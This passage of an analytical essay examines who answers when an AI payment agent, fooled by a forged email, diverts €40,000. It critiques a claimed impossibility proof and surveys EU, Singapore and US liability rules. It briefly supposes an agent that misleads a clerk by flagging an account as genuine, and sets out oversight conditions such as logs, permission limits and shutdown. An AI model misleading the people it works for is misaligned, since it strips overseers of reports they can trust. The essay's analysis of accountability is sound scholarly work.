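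*Mandato*, by contrast, restricts its rules to a closed language so that software can decide every case quickly and explain the decision in one line per rule. A company can use both approaches, since Baum and colleagues also want hard technical barriers around the agent. It could use a barrier to forbid unconfirmed account changes and also give the agent the reason for the rule, to cover cases the rule doesn't foresee, but only the barrier would be easy to audit.

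Baum and colleagues add two requirements for what happens after the agent has acted. First, people must be able to compare its conduct with the agenda, including patterns across many actions. In their example, an agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, yet over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision. Similarly, the payment agent might have a plausible reason for each account change it accepts, and only someone reviewing a whole month would notice that it has never rejected one. Justifications don't meet this requirement if there are too many for anyone to read. Second, the principal must be able to revise the agenda without retraining the system, and the revision must take effect promptly. Where high-risk systems can't meet these requirements, Baum and colleagues would postpone their use rather than lower the standard.

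If the manager gives the agent a good reason and the agent fails to act on it, the developer must answer for that failure. The manager must still answer too, because on this view answerability doesn't shrink when more people share it. But Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single human principal and say it needs further work before it covers an institution. The account therefore applies better to the manager who runs the agent than to the company that owes the money.

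### A judgement that nobody owns

In the payment case, the agent judged the new account genuine and the clerk clicked "approve". Formally, the judgement is the clerk's. In a workshop position paper, *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) calls such a judgement "unowned" when AI has shaped it and no person or institution is ready to stand behind it.

Ye's main example is peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers. One reviewer may use a language model to polish the wording of criticisms she worked out herself. Another may submit the model's criticisms without being able to evaluate them. Rules based only on whether someone used AI don't distinguish between the two. In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke a ban on language models, and rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent breaches. Ye objects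 that detecting a model's involvement doesn't show whether a reviewer could defend the review. Even a full record of who contributed what would show only where a judgement came from.

Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", points at which a person must be able to explain a decision, endorse it, respond to challenges and take charge of correcting it. The company could add one to every account change and ask the clerk to write down how she knows the account belongs to the supplier. "The agent said so" would not be enough. She could write little else in 72 seconds, so the checkpoint would at least show that the time limit is the problem.

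It could also encourage her to lie. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might see it as laziness. A clerk who expects a warning for admitting that she relied on the agent will write that she checked. Ye therefore wants people to be able to disclose AI's part in their work without an automatic penalty.

### An agent that demands an account

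In all the proposals so far, people question the agent or one another. *Designing for Accountable Agents* calls for agents that can both give accounts and demand them from people or other agents, and that can use the process to improve how the whole group works.

The paper illustrates the process with fictional robots in an earthquake zone. When one delivers supplies hours late, the human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial map before taking a detour. The robot replies that its rules allow such a request only if its map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour and postpones drone maintenance so the drones can map more often. A few days later, several drones fail. The operator's supervisor investigates, finds that the operator never consulted a maintenance technician, and makes doing so compulsory.

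There the supervisor questions the operator, but the paper's aim is to let software agents take that role too. An agent would decide whether an inquiry is worth the effort, question the person, judge the reply and use whatever powers it has. In the payment case, it might notice that the clerk has approved a changed account without recording a phone call. It could ask her why, hold the payment until she replied, and refer the matter to her manager if her reply was inadequate.

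The clerk would owe a reply because the company had told her to answer such questions. In effect the company would be questioning her through its software, so the agent would need no moral standing of its own. Novelli and colleagues' condition of recognised authority would apply to the company, and the agent would only exercise that authority. The stronger claim that she owes the agent itself an explanation would require an argument that an agent can be wronged, which the proposal doesn't include.

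An agent that demands accounts also needs a way to respond to bad ones. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, suggest three responses for AI assistants whose users behave badly: becoming more reserved, refusing a request, and trying to talk the user out of it. They have in mind abuse, self-harm and harm to others, but refusing to release a payment is the same kind of response. They recommend starting with mild responses and escalating only for clear or repeated violations.

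They also hold that nobody can be accountable for a violation they aren't responsible for. The agent deals with the clerk all day and perhaps never with the manager who set her time limit. If it could question only the clerk, it would get explanations only from the person with the least control, so it should also be able to question the manager, who has the most. It should use this power sparingly. *Designing for Accountable Agents* warns that accountability processes tend to add bureaucracy, and a clerk who had to justify all 200 approvals would have even less time to check them.

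### The conditions compared

| Condition | Which side bears it | Who proposes it | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable execution; a record the agent didn't write | Both: the agent acts through logged tools, the company keeps the log | Jovanović; Rosenbacke and colleagues | Compare the log with the bank's statement and the mail server |
| Bounded delegation; limited permissions | The human side sets the limits, the system stays within them | Jovanović; Rosenbacke and colleagues; Baum and colleagues | Have the agent attempt a forbidden action |
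| Human authorisation of high-impact acts | Human side | Jovanović | Look for a signed approval for each act on an agreed list |
| Refusal | Both | Jovanović | Submit a payment above the limit; count the clerk's rejections |
| Review with consequences | Human side | Jovanović; Rosenbacke and colleagues | Ask what changed after the last loss, and who paid |
| Giving an account | System side | *Designing for Accountable Agents* | Ask about a past payment and compare the reply with the record |
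| Demanding an account | The system asks, people answer | *Designing for Accountable Agents* | Approve a test payment without the required call |
| Improving as a result | Both | *Designing for Accountable Agents*; Baum and colleagues | Send a similar forged email again |
| Named owner | Human side | Rosenbacke and colleagues | Ask the owner to switch the agent off |
| Stated purpose | Human side | Rosenbacke and colleagues; Baum and colleagues | Look for permissions that the purpose doesn't need |
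| Expiry date | The human side sets it, the system stops | Rosenbacke and colleagues | See whether the agent stops on the day |
| Instructions expressible as reasons | Both: the principal writes them, the developer's system must use them | Baum and colleagues | Try cases that the written rules don't mention |
| An owned judgement | Human side | Ye | Ask the clerk to defend it without the agent's help |

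People have to do most of the work, including much of what the system is supposed to do. Giving and demanding accounts are the only tasks that are mainly the agent's, and the company still has to give it the authority to do them.

### Conditions whose removal makes accountability fail

One of these conditions is a minimum condition if, without it, no substitute would let a forum obtain an explanation for the €40,000, test it and impose a consequence. Four conditions qualify, all in a weaker form than originally proposed.

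Even without a named owner, the supplier knows which company owes it money and can pursue that company as a single body. Rosenbacke and colleagues refuse to accept "the organisation" as an answer, because committees can obscure who made a decision. That is a good reason to record a name, but the minimum the supplier needs is a way to trace the agent to a person or organisation. If the forged email also came from an AI agent whose operator nobody could identify, the company could study the email in detail and still have no one to hold accountable for the fraud. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) finds that existing means of redress fail in such cases, and proposes a technical method for tracing an agent's behaviour to an account at the firm that hosts its model. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that, in law, being able to see what an agent did doesn't assign responsibility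 to anyone.

Removing the independent log has a similar result. Bank statements and the original email would still show where the money went and why the agent might have changed the record. But if the company or the agent could rewrite all the evidence, the forum could not test what they said. The minimum is some evidence that whoever is answering can't alter. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a much fuller file that links the mandate, the budget limit, the other party's identity, the version of the policy in force, the payment and the outcome of any escalation. Such a file would shorten the inquiry considerably, though an investigator could manage with less.

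Review with consequences is necessary almost by definition. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a record alone provides answerability, while accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to correction, repair or a penalty. The consequence doesn't have to fall on the agent. Penalising the agent would require it to have a stable identity because it could copy itself and obtain new credentials, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out.

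Whoever has to answer for an approval must have had the power to refuse it. If the clerk could not refuse a payment, there is no point in asking her why she approved it. Her manager can still answer for giving her a job without that power, so accountability fails completely only if no human could have refused at any stage, including the decision to use the agent. Baum and colleagues apply the same idea when they base the principal's answerability on an earlier chance to take precautions. An agent that never refuses is dangerous, but its owners can answer for the danger.

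### Conditions that are good practice

Without limited permissions, the agent could do anything with the company's bank accounts. The company would then have more to answer for, and a court could easily reach that conclusion. Limits reduce the loss and give the forum a clear standard for judging conduct, but the forum can use other standards, such as what a careful business would do.

The same applies to human authorisation. If the payment had gone out without a clerk's involvement, the company would still have to explain why it let software send €40,000 to a new account. In the original case a clerk did authorise the payment, which mostly made it harder to see who was at fault.

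An agent's owner is also still answerable if the agent has no expiry date or written purpose, though a company has little excuse for omitting these entries, which are easy to provide and check. Accountability doesn't require an agent that can demand accounts either, since managers and auditors can ask the same questions.

Giving an account is harder to classify. If the agent can't explain itself, an engineer may be able to reconstruct what it did from the logs and the email, and the company can answer on that basis. This preserves accountability but not the two-sided arrangement, which by definition requires an answer from the system. Anyone who proposes the agent's own account as a minimum condition has to show that it supplies something the records can't.

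Whether accountability requires improvement depends on what accountability is for. A court that orders the company to pay has held it to account, even if the company falls for the same trick a week later. Kun, who counts the update as part of the process, would disagree. But if improvement were necessary, nobody could tell whether a forum had held the company to account until they saw how it handled another forged email.

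Explaining the reasons for its instructions would probably have made the agent safer. But a company that gave it only a crude rule can still explain why it chose that rule, and a forum can find the explanation inadequate. The company needs reasons for its choice, whether or not its software can use them.

### Conditions too vague to check

Some of Jovanović's terms need replacing before an auditor could use them. An auditor could check for "high-impact" acts if the company listed which acts the term covers, and for "reality-binding review" if someone named the forum, its powers and a deadline. It's hard to see what an auditor would look for under "somatic witness".

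*The Answerability Protocol* (Jovanović, 2026), another preprint, proposes a "minimal" standard under which a system or institution names seven things: its claim, its grounds, what would prove it wrong, a "cost horizon", what would trigger a revision, a "binding mechanism" and an outside witness or trace. "Cost horizon" and "binding mechanism" have the same problem, but asking what would prove a claim wrong is useful. The agent claimed that the new account belonged to the supplier, and the obvious way to test this was to call the supplier on the old number. A company could require the agent to state such a test for every account change, and an auditor could confirm that someone had carried it out.

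Ownership of a judgement is harder to repair. If the clerk couldn't defend her approval, the manager could still answer for the way she had to work, so her ownership isn't a minimum condition for holding the company to account, though it affects whether blaming her would be fair. An auditor could pick ten approvals and ask her to defend them, but she might have prepared her reasons that morning, or have judged carefully at the time and forgotten why. Asking her before the money leaves avoids both problems but takes up more of her four hours.

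## A claimed proof that accountability fails above a level of AI autonomy

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu (2026) claims to prove that for some systems no conditions, including those on these lists, would be enough to ensure accountability. The preprint appeared in April 2026 and was revised in June. It deals with groups in which people and AI agents react to one another, such as traders working alongside trading software. Tibebu argues that once the agents act independently enough, no division of responsibility among the members can satisfy four modest requirements. On this account, audits and oversight boards can't help unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

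The claimed proof is unsound. Several of its steps are mistaken, and its central conflict arises just as easily for two motorists as for people and AI agents. A sound proof would be very useful, because a company could use it to decide when to stop looking for a better list of conditions.

### Four requirements for dividing responsibility

In Tibebu's model, an accountability framework gives each member of a group a share of the responsibility, between 0 and 1, for each type of outcome. AI agents are members too, so they can receive shares. A framework is legitimate if it satisfies four axioms:

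- Attributability: a member bears a share of an outcome only if acting differently would have changed the outcome's probability.
- Foreseeability: a member's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome given what that member did and knew at the time.
- Non-vacuity: for each type of outcome, at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum, which can be very small.
- Completeness: the shares for each type of outcome add up to 1.

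The foreseeability axiom is the most unusual of these. Under it, the clerk in the payment case could bear 60% of the responsibility for the lost €40,000 only if the loss was at least 60% likely given what she knew when she clicked "approve".

Nobody in this model asks for an explanation or gives one. The framework includes remedies, but none of the axioms restricts them. The theorem is therefore about dividing responsibility, which is only part of what a forum does when it holds someone to account in Bovens's sense.

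### How autonomy is supposed to limit foresight

Tibebu measures four kinds of autonomy, two of which determine the result. Executive autonomy is the probability that an agent does something outside the set of actions its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the information in the agent's beliefs that nobody could recover from the supervisor's beliefs. It is 0 if the supervisor's beliefs fully determine the agent's, and 1 if the two are unrelated. The agent's compound autonomy is the product of these two measures. For example, a diagnostic model that acts outside its approved set 30% of the time and has an epistemic autonomy of 0.85 has a compound autonomy of 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255.

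The other ingredient is a feedback loop that contains at least one human and one AI agent. The payment agent described so far isn't in one, because it passes payments to the clerk and doesn't adjust to her decisions. If it learned from her rejections and changed how it prepared the next payment, the two would form a loop.

The proof then takes four steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on how the members of a loop react to one another. By attributability, nobody outside the loop can bear a share of them.
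2. To foresee such an outcome, each member has to predict the others, including at least one agent that acts partly on beliefs nobody else can see. Tibebu infers that no member's foresight can exceed 1 − A, where A is the lowest compound autonomy of any agent in the loop.
3. By foreseeability, no member's share can exceed 1 − A either. In a loop of n members, the shares therefore total at most n(1 − A).
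4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if n(1 − A) is less than 1. This happens when A is greater than 1 − 1/n.

Tibebu calls the threshold 1 − 1/n the Accountability Horizon, where n is the size of the smallest mixed loop in the group. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten, so smaller loops reach it at lower levels of autonomy. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

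The proof also requires each agent to behave like a mixture of two policies, one that follows human wishes and one of its own. Tibebu concedes that this assumption is less natural for systems trained end to end, whose training data contains human intentions only implicitly, and offers a more general version for them. The feedback must also be damped so that the group settles into a single equilibrium.

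### Traders, doctors and officials

In the main example, ten human traders and compliance officers work with eight trading agents, and the smallest mixed loop has three members. The lowest compound autonomy is 0.621. Each member can therefore bear a share of at most 0.379, and the three together at most 1.137, which is just enough for their shares to total 1. Tibebu then raises the agents' executive and epistemic autonomy in stages.

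| Lowest compound autonomy | Most that the three members can bear together | Share that nobody can bear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.621 | 1.137 | 0 |
| 0.667 (the threshold) | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

At 0.700, each member can bear at most 0.300, so the framework can't assign 10% of the responsibility to anyone.

A hospital with five physicians and three AI systems is well below the threshold. A diagnostic model passes its results to a treatment recommender, which advises a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model. The lowest compound autonomy in this loop is 0.175, so its three members could bear a total responsibility of up to 2.475. In a third example, officials review the work of four AI systems that draft policy and summarise public comments. The officials give the systems no feedback within the same round of decisions,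 so there is no mixed loop, and Tibebu holds that such a group can satisfy the axioms at any level of autonomy.

Tibebu suggests that organisations use this calculation to test their own systems. An organisation whose system is above the threshold has to reduce autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or assign it to people who lacked the necessary influence or foresight.

The claim that transparency can't solve the problem is partly a matter of definition. If the trading agents report their beliefs to a supervisor, their epistemic autonomy falls, because the supervisor shares more of what they know. For an agent with an executive autonomy of 0.95, epistemic autonomy might fall from 0.74 to 0.50. Its compound autonomy would then fall from about 0.70 to 0.475, well below the threshold for a loop of three, although the agent could still do everything it did before. Audit records made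 after the event don't lower epistemic autonomy, because they don't affect what anyone knew at the time.

### Two careless drivers

Suppose two drivers speed towards a crossing where neither can see the other, and they collide. Given what each driver knew, the chance of a collision was 5%. Under the foreseeability axiom, each can bear at most 0.05 of the responsibility, or 0.10 between them, but completeness requires a total of 1. The axioms therefore conflict even without AI or a feedback loop, yet nobody would conclude that 90% of the responsibility for the crash is impossible to assign.

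The axioms can also conflict when no outcome is rare. Suppose a payment can end in three ways: the money reaches the supplier, it reaches a fraudster, or it stays in the bank. The clerk's probabilities for these outcomes add up to 1, and so do the agent's, so their combined foresight is 2. Completeness requires the shares of responsibility for each outcome to add up to 1, which makes 3 in total, but no share may exceed the corresponding foresight. The axioms therefore cannot all hold, whatever the probabilities are, and the same is true of any group with more types of outcome than members. The company could avoid this by counting fraud and delay as one type, but then it could not treat them differently. This group has no loop either, so Tibebu is wrong to say that groups without mixed loops can always satisfy the axioms.

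Tibebu wrongly treats foresight as a cap on responsibility, on the principle that people can't be obliged to do what they are unable to do. Both drivers could have slowed down, and a 5% risk was reason enough to do so. Tibebu also cites the view that a defendant in a tort case should pay in proportion to the probability of having caused the harm, but that is different from how likely the harm seemed beforehand. If a factory's emissions were 60% likely to have caused a resident's illness, the factory might pay 60% of the damages, even if it had put the chance of that resident falling ill at 1%.

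A cap on these terms can also reward ignorance. If the clerk's manager had read the bank's warnings about forged emails, he might have put the risk of losing money to fraud that year at 40%. By not reading them, he would keep his estimate, and therefore his largest possible share, close to zero.

A more sensible axiom would require a minimum level of foresight before anyone bears responsibility, but would not cap a person's share at the exact probability. Each driver could then bear half. The impossibility would return only if everyone involved fell below the minimum, which is essentially the responsibility gap that Matthias described in 2004.

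### Little information doesn't mean low probability

The limit of 1 − A on foresight fails for a separate reason. Tibebu argues that a member of a loop can have only limited information about an outcome when the agents' beliefs are hidden, and infers from this that the member can give the outcome only a limited probability. This doesn't follow, because people can confidently expect something without any special information about it.

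Suppose the trading loop ends 95 days out of 100 holding more of one company's shares than the rules allow. A compliance officer who can't see the agents' beliefs will still put the probability of a breach tomorrow at 0.95. If the agents' compound autonomy is 0.700, Tibebu's lemma limits her foresight to 0.300. All three members could know the breach rate, and their foresight would then total 2.85, making completeness easy to satisfy.

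The full proof in the appendix doesn't fix this. Tibebu calculates how accurately a member can predict an agent's action by treating the hidden part of the agent's beliefs as if it made every guess wrong. But someone who knows nothing about an agent's reasoning can guess that it will do what it usually does, and will often be right. The preceding proof, which covers a single pair of agents, starts with a better formula. It limits foresight to the outcome's prior probability (its probability before anyone learns anything specific) plus a term that grows with the available information. For the compliance officer, this would give the correct limit of 0.95. Tibebu then drops the prior from the formula without explanation, and doesn't restore it in the proof for the whole loop.

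Restoring the prior leaves a narrower claim. If three members learn nothing specific about an outcome, their foresight adds up to less than 1 only when the outcome's prior probability is below one third. Autonomy can still matter, because it may stop people from noticing warning signs. But most harms that lead to an inquiry have a prior probability far below one third, and for those the axioms usually fail even when the agents have no autonomy.

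### The promise below the threshold

Tibebu also claims that a legitimate division of responsibility always exists below the threshold. The proof constructs one by giving each member a share proportional to their foresight. If two members foresee an outcome at 0.6 and 0.9, their shares are 0.4 and 0.6, both within the cap. If they each foresee it at 0.01, their shares are 0.5 each, fifty times the cap. The construction therefore works only if the members' foresight adds up to at least 1.

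Tibebu derives this total from the NESS test, a legal test of whether an act was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. The test can show that the clerk's approval helped to cause the loss, but not how likely she thought the loss was, or that her estimate and the agent's must total 1. Tibebu then claims that some member's foresight must be at least 1 − A, but the lemma established only that each member's foresight is at most 1 − A.

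In the hospital example, 2.475 is the most foresight the lemma would permit the physician and the two AI systems to have. If each of them actually estimated a particular patient's chance of death at 2%, their shares could total only 0.06, but Tibebu's calculation would still classify the hospital as a place where legitimate accountability is possible.

The two halves of the theorem can also contradict each other. Tibebu classifies a group by the least autonomous agent in any of its mixed loops. Suppose a firm has two separate loops of three members, one in which every agent has a compound autonomy of 0.9 and another that includes a scheduling program with an autonomy of 0. The figure for the whole firm is 0, so a legitimate division should exist. But the lemma limits each member of the more autonomous loop to a share of 0.1, or 0.3 in total, so by Tibebu's argument no legitimate division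 exists for that loop's outcomes.

### Managers outside the loop, and machines inside it

Tibebu first excludes everyone outside the loop. He argues in the appendix that changing an outsider's action leaves the equations for the loop's members unchanged, and so can't affect the outcome. In a causal model, changing one person's action always leaves the equations for everyone else unchanged, but it can still affect the outcome by changing the inputs to those equations. If the manager cut the clerk's time from four hours to two, the clerk would react to time pressure as she always does, but she would have 36 seconds per payment instead of 72.

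The manager can therefore affect what happens in the loop and bear a share of the responsibility. The exclusion would hold only for a loop that nobody outside could influence. Such a loop is hard to imagine in Tibebu's trading example, where 18 members form 77 mixed loops. The error matters for the debate over who should be held accountable because it excludes managers and developers, the people whom supporters of the humans-only position most want to question.

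The axioms also depend on assigning some of the responsibility to machines. In the hospital loop, the lemma limits the physician's share to 0.825, so the two AI systems must carry at least 0.175. If only humans could bear responsibility, a loop with a single human would fail as soon as its agents had any compound autonomy. Tibebu advises organisations that need "traditional human-centred accountability" to keep their systems below the threshold, but on the theorem's own terms that wouldn't be enough.

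The theorem isn't an argument for a two-sided arrangement either. Tibebu's model gives a diagnostic system a 0.175 share of responsibility but doesn't include anything the system would have to do to answer for it. In the model, any responsibility given to a machine also reduces what is left for people, which a two-sided arrangement doesn't allow.

### What the 3,000 simulations checked

Tibebu tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups of five humans and five AI agents, connected at one of three densities. In the main experiment, every group above the threshold had some responsibility that nobody could bear, and no group below it did. Among groups above the threshold, the average share of responsibility that nobody could bear rose from 0.11 at the lowest density to 0.28 at the highest.

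Algebra guaranteed the perfect result. For each group, the program calculated the unassignable share as 1 − n(1 − A), or as zero if there was no shortfall. That expression is positive exactly when A exceeds 1 − 1/n. The program assumed the disputed limit on foresight, so running it couldn't have exposed the problem with the compliance officer or the two drivers. Tibebu acknowledges that the experiments check only the model's internal consistency and don't show that it describes real systems.

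As a next step, Tibebu suggests estimating autonomy in real deployments from records of which actions humans approved and comparisons between human and AI predictions. If each measure is off by 0.025, compound autonomy could be off by as much as 0.05, enough to make it unclear whether the original trading system, at 0.621, is above or below the threshold of 0.667. More precise measurements would not fix the proof, however.

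### Collective responsibility as a way out

Tibebu concedes that the result depends on dividing responsibility among individuals. Groups of members could instead hold some responsibility jointly, which might allow the framework to assign all of it. Tibebu leaves the details to a companion paper. But companies are already held accountable as single bodies, so the supplier can claim its €40,000 without dividing up the fault.

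Tibebu also considers traditions that treat responsibility as shared, such as Ubuntu and Confucian relational ethics. Tibebu writes that the impossibility would disappear entirely if attributability required only that the group as a whole could affect the outcome. But the foreseeability axiom would have to change as well. Under the weaker attributability requirement, members outside the loop could take the remaining responsibility only if they had some foresight of the outcome, and Tibebu assumes that anyone who can't affect an outcome has none.

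Tibebu also concedes that an organisation might settle for assigning less than all of the responsibility. If it required only 90%, the threshold for a loop of three would rise to 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.700, which equals the autonomy of the trading system that failed. Tibebu objects that unassigned responsibility is hard to distinguish from a failure to find the responsible people. That is a fair worry about investigations, but it doesn't show that responsibility comes in a fixed quantity.

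Few people seem to have responded to the theorem so far. Blanchette accepts it as "a proven impossibility", claims to have derived the same result independently, and applies it to legal disputes over criminal risk scores, algorithmic discrimination and medical AI. He proposes that institutions not create authority where they can't establish who caused what. This is a reasonable precaution for an AI agent with access to a bank account, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. His agreement adds little support for the proof unless his derivation avoids these errors.

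### Responsibility that doesn't have to add up to one

In 2004, Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility that has no completeness requirement. A party's act is decisive if the outcome would have changed had that party acted differently. The party's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make its act decisive, or 0 if it already was. Anyone who played no part in causing the outcome scores 0.

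Suppose a committee of 11 approves a proposal by 6 votes to 5. Each of the six could have defeated it by switching sides alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote was 11 to 0, five other members would have to switch before any one member's vote became decisive, so each member's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

In the payment case, the money would have stayed in the bank if either the agent had not changed the account or the clerk had not approved the payment. Both acts were decisive, so each party has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the total is 2. If a second agent would have made the same change, the first agent's score falls to 1/2, because its act would be decisive only if someone stopped the second agent. The second agent scores 0 because it never acted, so it did not contribute to the loss. The clerk still scores 1 because she could have stopped the payment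 on her own.

People usually demand explanations this way. The manager can ask the clerk why she approved the payment and an engineer why the agent changed the record, and a full answer from one doesn't reduce what the other has to explain. Money is different because the shares have to add up. If the company and the developer agree to split a €40,000 loss, their payments must total €40,000, although under joint and several liability the law may let the supplier recover all of it from either of them. Completeness is therefore a sensible rule for dividing a loss, but not a minimum condition for accountability.

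The measure also gives the fraudster a score of 1, so it can't distinguish a criminal from a hurried clerk. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages a party's responsibility over the situations that he or she considered possible. If the clerk thought that one changed account in a thousand was fraudulent, her degree of blame for approving this one would be about 0.001. That seems too low if she could easily have checked by phone, but it isn't a contradiction, because the other 0.999 doesn't have to be assigned to anyone.

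Anyone who wants causal shares that add up can use the Shapley value from game theory. It averages the difference each party makes on joining, across every order in which the parties could join one at a time. Losing the money requires both the agent's change and the clerk's approval, so whichever party joins second makes the difference. Each is second in one of the two possible orders, so each receives 1/2. These shares satisfy completeness without any limit based on foresight.

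### Judging a system by what it should have known

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adapt this causal approach to decisions people share with AI. They object that the Shapley value can assign a party more blame just because it contributed more to a task. They also think responsibility should depend on what an AI system ought to have known as well as on its actual effects, a standard under which a party would gain nothing by remaining ignorant.

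The claimed proof starts from a measure of blameworthiness developed by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. An action's blameworthiness is how much it raised the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative. Suppose clerks working alone lose 3 payments in every 10,000 to fraud, while clerks working with the agent lose 8. The blameworthiness of using the agent is then 0.0008 − 0.0003 = 0.0005. If using the agent lowered the probability of loss, the blameworthiness would be 0.

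Qi and colleagues then reduce this figure to reflect any savings. With a discount factor of 0.6, it would fall to 0.0003. They define the factor as depending on the expected costs of the two ways of working but don't fix a formula. A company would prefer a formula that lowers the figure more, but the money it saves on clerks doesn't help a supplier who hasn't been paid.

The framework uses different rules to assign responsibility for a particular mistake. It assumes an AI system that decides a case itself when it is confident and passes it to a human when it isn't. In essay grading, their first case study, a teacher would see only the essays the model was unsure about. The main test is whether the same mistake would have happened if humans had handled everything:

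| Would humans alone have made the mistake? | Did the AI ask for human help? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either way | The AI and whoever designed its rule for asking |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed its rule for asking |
| Yes | Yes | The human who decided |

The middle row is surprising, because asking for help would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues defend it by arguing that a responsible AI system should always consider whether a human might prevent a bad outcome. Tibebu's attributability axiom would forbid holding the system responsible if its failure to ask made no difference to the probability of the mistake. Qi and colleagues seem closer to ordinary judgement here. A night guard who sleeps through a burglary bears some responsibility, even if the burglars would have escaped anyway.

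Like Tibebu, they name the AI as a responsible party without explaining what it would have to do. It is more useful to name whoever designed the rule for when the AI asks for help, because that person can explain why it didn't ask when a bank account changed, and can change the rule.

The scheme works less well when the AI asks a person for help but misleads them. Suppose the agent had flagged the new account and added that it looked genuine. The clerk trusts the note and approves the payment, though she would have phoned the supplier if she had been working alone. The loss belongs in the table's top row, so the agent and the designer are responsible and the clerk isn't. Qi and colleagues justify that row by saying that a request for human help could have prevented the mistake, but here the agent did ask for help. Whether the clerk should share the responsibility depends on how far she could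 reasonably rely on the note, which their rules don't cover.

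## Legal rules and proposals for dividing liability between people and AI agents

The company owes the supplier €40,000 under a contract, and paying a fraudster instead usually doesn't cancel that debt. A court can therefore order the company to pay without deciding how far the clerk could rely on the agent's note. Liability is harder to settle when the injured person has no contract with anyone, when the company tries to recover its loss from the developer, or when nobody can tell whose agent caused the harm.

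In the EU and the US, such claims are brought against people or organisations. Constantino writes that AI systems in the EU currently have no legal capacity to be held accountable themselves. Some lawyers and economists want to change the law so that an AI agent could be liable alongside the people it works for, as a human agent can.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and places most of its duties on the developers ("providers") and deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime so that people can trace faults. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

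Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that whoever oversees it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also suspend the system and alert the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk. Article 26 doesn't mention time, so a regulator who objected to 72 seconds per payment would have to treat time as part of "support".

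Constantino holds that these oversight duties bind developers and deployers together, but concedes that the law is too new for anyone to know whether authorities will apply it that way.

Under the EU AI Act, companies answer mainly to a national market surveillance authority, which can demand documents and logs and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions can also demand an explanation from the deployer. This right is the closest the Act comes to making a company answer to an injured person.

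The supplier has no such right, because paying invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses. If the company also used the agent to evaluate the clerk's work, that use would probably be high-risk, and the Act would then protect the clerk more than the supplier.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the EU had moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

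### Suing over defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defect in their product, even if they were not at fault. It counts software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

In Vallor and Vierkant's example, an AI system's wrong diagnosis leaves a patient permanently disabled. To win against the developer under the directive, she would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the developer holds nearly all the technical evidence. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court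 to presume it. The developer can rebut these presumptions, but will find that difficult if it can't explain its own system. The directive therefore gives developers a financial reason to build systems they can explain.

The directive also partly addresses Matthias's argument that a manufacturer can't fairly be held responsible for a lift that changed its own settings after delivery. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer can still avoid liability in many cases by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

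But Matthias's stranded executive would get nothing for his missed meeting, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. Only natural persons can claim under it, so neither the supplier nor the company could use it to claim the €40,000.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore depend on each member state's own law.

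### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers and access to tools before they deploy it, decide when a person must approve its actions, test and monitor it, and train the people who use it. Organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework is voluntary and creates no forum for holding organisations to account, so one that ignores it can be held to account only by a court under ordinary law.

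The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have enacted laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws prevent an AI agent from being held liable, but they don't make anyone else liable in its place.

Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. A hospital, for example, can't escape liability simply by saying that "the algorithm decided", but it can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

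| Rule | Who must answer | Forum | Effect in the payment case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | The company | A civil court | The company still owes €40,000 |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | A market surveillance authority; sometimes the person affected | None, because paying invoices isn't high-risk |
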